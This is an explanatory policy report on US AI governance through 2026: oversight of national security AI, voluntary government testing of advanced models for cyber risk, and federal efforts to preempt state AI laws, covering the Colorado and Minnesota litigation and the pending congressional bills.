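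Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, gave a more modest reason for outside review in Just Security. She argued that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the operation. NSM-25 required no report to Congress, and she urged lawmakers to ask how agencies were carrying it out.

### Watchdogs and the defense law since 2025

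In January 2025 Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2026) describes earlier quorum failures and a chronic lack of resources. Patel and Toomey's plan dealt with terms, qualifications and money, but did not address a president dismissing the members. A new AI board built to their design could fail in the same way.

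In March 2025 Homeland Security moved to lay off nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, one of the two internal watchdogs that Patel had described as too weak.

Congress did act on military and intelligence AI that December, in the annual defense law. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of defense bills, according to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. Toh (2025) analyzed the bill in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, written for Tech Policy Press shortly before it passed. The president signed the bill on December 18, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

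Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair and lawful. Section 6603 requires testing standards for widely available models, such as ChatGPT, that the agencies use. Toh called this framework "threadbare" compared with NSM-25, which had specified the risks to look for and how to reduce them. He still valued it because it established that Congress, as well as the president, may set rules for national security AI.

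Congress also increased its oversight of autonomous weapons. Under section 1061, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its internal rules for developing such weapons. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver, and state how long the waiver is expected to last. Section 1654 bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service and allows only federal employees and members of the armed forces to make the decision to fire.

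Toh's harshest criticism was of changes to contracting rules. Companies previously had to certify their cost data on qualifying contracts worth $2 million or more. Congress raised the threshold to $10 million and exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a group that includes many technology firms. Toh argued that these changes would make it harder for the government to detect overcharging just as it came to depend more on those firms.

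In a 2025 email to supporters, *Trump's order on AI is just a messaging exercise*, the Brennan Center called the law's AI rules "a step in the right direction."

### Trump's replacement memorandum

Toh had called the fate of NSM-25 uncertain. On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded it "and associated guidance," which removed the framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. The duties in the defense law remained, because a president cannot repeal a statute.

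In the new memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House ordered a policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. The policy was to match M-25-21, OMB's rules for ordinary agencies, as far as "appropriate." This moved toward the common baseline Patel and Toomey had wanted, but M-25-21 requires less than the Biden rules did, and the officials drafting the policy could decide how much of M-25-21 to adopt.

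Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but gave neither PCLOB nor Congress a role in checking them. He also prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," which adds little, since unlawful surveillance is already against the law. The Pentagon also had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. If it loosens the directive, it will need fewer waivers, and Congress will receive fewer of the reports that Toh welcomed.

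Outside readers disagreed about the direction of policy. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the references to constitutional rights as "lip service." Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought NSPM-11 and an executive order signed three days earlier showed the administration becoming more careful. His description fits the order better than NSPM-11, because the order concerns the risks of the models themselves.

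### Testing advanced models for cyber risk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Trump postponed a first order on the subject in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). On June 2 he signed a nearly identical one, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

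Developers may submit their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days of classified testing. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where developers and critical infrastructure operators can find and fix software flaws. Trump expressly disclaimed any power to require a license or permit for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

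In an analysis published on June 16, the Brennan Center raised three main questions, beginning with who would run the tests. The order gives the job jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury understood banking security but lacked the expertise to lead work on AI risks across the government.

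The Center then asked who decides whether a model is safe to release. Testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and repairs can take longer than 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the 30 days apply to the earlier step of sharing a model with trusted partners, though the Center described them as the limit before a model can be "released broadly." Because the process is voluntary, a developer could apparently release a model over the testers' objections, though the Center wrote that developers knew this could bring legal and financial backlash.

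The venture capitalist David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March. The Center, citing media reports, wrote that he still helped persuade Trump to hold back the May draft, then dropped his opposition once the testing period was shortened. It added that some developers had donated to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

The Center cited two disputes between the government and Anthropic as evidence that the government could be arbitrary. By its account, the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new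 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Center's article dates Mythos 5 to April, but Anthropic released only an earlier version that month, Mythos Preview, and only to selected organizations.

The export restriction supports the Center's point about unpredictability, because Commerce acted before the new testing process could begin. It also shows that the government has compulsory powers over models even though testing is voluntary. The suggestion that the Pentagon dispute motivated the restriction is weaker. The Center presented it as an open question, noted that the administration's allies denied it, and offered no direct evidence.

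NSPM-11 adopts the government's position in the contract dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that a mission depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An exception for a supplier can last at most a year, the kind of limit the Center had sought for waivers of AI safeguards.

In August the administration told companies that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would stay outside the testing program. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the decision by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties. That difference is also a reason to test open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one once people have copied it.

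The Center wanted Congress to create an independent authority that would test advanced models and might also license them. It also wanted binding cybersecurity standards and hearings on the risks. Patel's proposed board would examine how agencies use AI on people, while this authority would examine what companies release. Both would need Congress to give them powers and money. By July, Congress was considering a broader bill on advanced models, the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought its safety framework was the best yet proposed at the federal level, but that the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would also displace state AI laws on a large scale.

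## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Bullock's complaint about the Great American AI Act was about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law. Congress has used that power in fields such as aviation, copyright and medical device safety, each time replacing state rules with federal ones. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have also tried other ways to block state AI laws.

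| Method | What happens to the state's law | Does a federal rule replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preemption | The state cannot enforce it where it conflicts with federal law | Yes |
| Moratorium | The state cannot make or enforce AI laws for a fixed period | Not necessarily |
| Condition on federal funds | It stays valid, but keeping it costs the state money | Not necessarily |
| Executive order directing lawsuits | It stays valid unless a court strikes it down | No |

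### The ten-year ban of 2025

House Republicans put a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act." It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with certain exceptions.

Under the Senate Commerce Committee's version of the ban, a state that kept regulating AI could lose its share of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure and rural broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, then ruled that the provision could affect only $500 million in new funding for the bill to pass with a simple majority. Divided evenly, that is $10 million per state, which a large state could easily give up.

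On June 30, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's rights over their own likeness. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics feared that this condition would cancel the exemption. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* predicted instead that states would disguise AI rules as general laws to get around the ban.

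The compromise lasted a day before the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, according to *New Laws Show How States Are Checking AI Developers* (Marshall, Elliott and Wood, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes opponents including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in November House Republican leaders considered reviving preemption through the annual defense bill. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

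### The Center's case against the moratorium

The Brennan Center published its case against the moratorium on June 27, 2025, four days before the vote. It argued first that nothing would replace the state laws. Congress had recently passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images shared without consent, but no comprehensive AI law, so the moratorium would create a "regulatory void." R Street answered that the moratorium spared generally applicable law, including civil rights statutes, consumer protection and ordinary lawsuits for damages. Those laws would fill only part of the void, since a general ban on fraud, for example, does not require a campaign to label a fake video of its opponent.

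The Center also argued that a ban would override the choices of both parties. Republican-led and Democratic-led states had enacted more than 149 key AI laws since 2019, in at least 40 states plus the District of Columbia. The Center based this count on laws tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures, but did not explain what made a law "key." The total depends on that definition. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counted 99 AI laws enacted in 2024 and 136 in 2025 by late November. R Street wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws," but that figure resembles the number of bills introduced, which MultiState put at 1,136 for 2025.

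Finally, the Center found that most of the laws it analyzed regulate users' abuse of AI rather than how companies design or develop it. It concluded that freezing state law would do little to relieve developers, because few states had burdened them. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's monthly update, gives some independent support, describing most state AI laws as aimed at specific harms such as deepfakes. However, a law about a specific harm can still put the legal duty on the company that supplies the tool rather than the user.

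The Center wrote that the moratorium could stop 149 laws. But it was unsure whether the ban would cover laws on AI users, which make up most of that total, so 149 is an upper limit that assumes a broad reading of the text.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Center called the evidence for this weak. It said state privacy laws in California and Illinois had not derailed innovation, but it gave no figures on the costs of those laws.

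Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law made a more precise argument in the *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) to a House Judiciary subcommittee that September. He argued that developing the most advanced models is a federal matter, even while Congress does nothing, because they affect national security and the whole economy, and that a state's authority ends at its border. A developer spends several months and a great deal of money training a model once, then sells it everywhere. It cannot afford 50 training runs, so one large state's rule on training also governs people in other states, who cannot vote there.

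The obvious difficulty is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, although most of the farms were in other states. Frazier replied that California's law did not force farmers to change their whole production process, and that "a pig is a pig," whereas a model trained to satisfy one state differs from a model trained for another. No court has yet had to decide whether that distinction holds. If it does, developers can already challenge such laws under the Constitution, which makes a moratorium less necessary.

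The cost of complying with different state laws also depends on what those laws require. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and Bullock found their transparency provisions substantially identical. The provisions require companies to publish documents on how they handle catastrophic risks. A company could largely satisfy all three states with one document, without a second training run. Conflicting requirements for training itself would cost far more, and Frazier was right that a developer could not meet them by offering different versions of its product in different states.

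Frazier would leave the regulation of AI use to the states, including rules on deceptive practices and disclosure. If the Center described the existing state laws correctly, he would leave most of them in place. The ten-year ban went well beyond what his argument supports.

### A ban limited to model development

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which is much closer to Frazier's position. It would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft exempts generally applicable laws and, less clearly, activities after a model's release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

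The Center's finding about misuse was a good argument against a ban on nearly all AI laws. It is weaker against a ban on development laws alone, because it suggests that most existing state laws would survive. The objection about a void is weaker too, since the draft would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The Center wrote a year before the draft appeared and did not consider a ban paired with federal duties.

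Two parts of its case still apply. It had warned that courts would struggle to separate laws on developers from laws on users, and Bullock's reading of the draft supports this. He expects judges to consider a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law shielded from state rules. By the same logic, courts could strike down a law on companies that operate chatbots if those companies can comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many states' child safety rules for chatbots.

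The Center also wanted states to pass "robust regulations" for developers, and noted that few had done so. A ban on state regulation of AI development would therefore mostly block laws that do not exist yet. Bullock considered this the more serious harm, since the risks may grow faster than Congress can respond. Anyone using the Center's argument against the draft would have to defend what states might do by 2029, and the count of 149 laws does little to support that case.

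### The legal limits of the December 2025 order

After Congress twice declined to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with "onerous" laws were to lose some federal broadband money not needed for building networks. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or consumers or prevent fraud.

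The Brennan Center called the order "more bark than bite" and "little more than political theater." It argued that Congress had not given the president power to preempt state AI laws and that the order created no new grounds for the Justice Department to sue.

Federal agencies could not easily block state AI laws without a new statute from Congress. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that an existing statute overrides state AI laws, judges will decide for themselves whether it does.

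The Center argued that the administration could not change funding terms that Congress had set. This is generally true, but how well it protects the states depends on how much discretion the broadband statute gives the Commerce Department. The Center did not examine that question.

The Center's argument is weakest on the state laws themselves. It judged virtually all those in effect to be on solid legal ground, partly because the technology industry can easily afford lawsuits and had not challenged most of them. The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that a law is sound, because companies have other reasons not to sue. A law may not have taken effect, or may cost them too little to justify a lawsuit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law on advanced models by publishing what Bullock called a "barebones" framework. Laws on election deepfakes often bind campaigns and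 other speakers, so the technology industry has less reason to challenge them. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from Addicting Info, reported in October 2026 that a federal court had blocked parts of Montana's election deepfake law.

### Colorado, and what else followed

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, and its first visible action came in Colorado, according to LexBlog. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of "high-risk" AI to guard against discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called the move the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation.

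The department relied on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause rather than the order. It argued that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Three days later a magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the pause, which made it less of a defeat for the state. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

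No court ruled on that before the state replaced the law. Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the new law as narrower and based on notice. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and people can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* noted that the changes could make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

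Federal pressure probably contributed, given the timing, but Colorado had its own doubts about the 2024 law. The state had already delayed it after heavy criticism from industry, and Polis, a Democrat, had publicly supported the federal moratorium. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found that legislatures elsewhere had also begun to prefer transparency duties to impact assessments in 2025, before Trump's order.

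The order's influence is clearer in Virginia. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, the threat to broadband funds influenced lawmakers there to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline to list the offending state laws. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state or taken one to court, but it overlooked the court action involving Colorado.

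The task force's work has also extended to a law against misuse of AI, a kind of law the Center thought most states had passed. Minnesota bars the operators of websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026, shortly before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department told the court the law goes further than federal law, but took no side on whether to suspend it. The court had not ruled as of August 20.

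On July 1, the FTC took a different approach by proposing a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, meaning that federal regulation overrides it even though Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the FTC adopts the statement and someone relies on it in court, the dispute will test the Center's point about judicial deference.

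Most states kept legislating. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills by Republicans. Illinois passed its audit requirement for developers of advanced models with nearly unanimous support. The Center was right that the order could not stop states from making AI laws, and about what the Justice Department would need in court. But "political theater" understates the order's effect, since Colorado dropped its strongest safeguards without losing a case and Virginia backed off without losing any money.

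### The bills before Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Passing one will take votes from both parties, as a June commentary on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog pointed out (WLF 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan now have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. This comes close to the approach Bullock had called reasonable, in which Congress overrides state rules only where it enacts equivalent federal ones.

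On November 19 Trahan proposed going further in the states' favor with "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's prospects.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws, make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September.

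In *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, the Center's public list of federal bills, Ruppert (2026) describes "growing momentum for AI regulation" and asks how Congress will act. A bill's inclusion in the list does not imply the Center's endorsement. The Center's clearest statement of what it wants from Congress is still its June 2026 call for an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. The Senate proposal would provide some of that power, but it would block the state laws that the Center defended in 2025.

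A federal minimum standard fits the Center's 2025 arguments more easily, since it would fill the gap in federal regulation and let states adopt stronger protections. But developers would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal standard.
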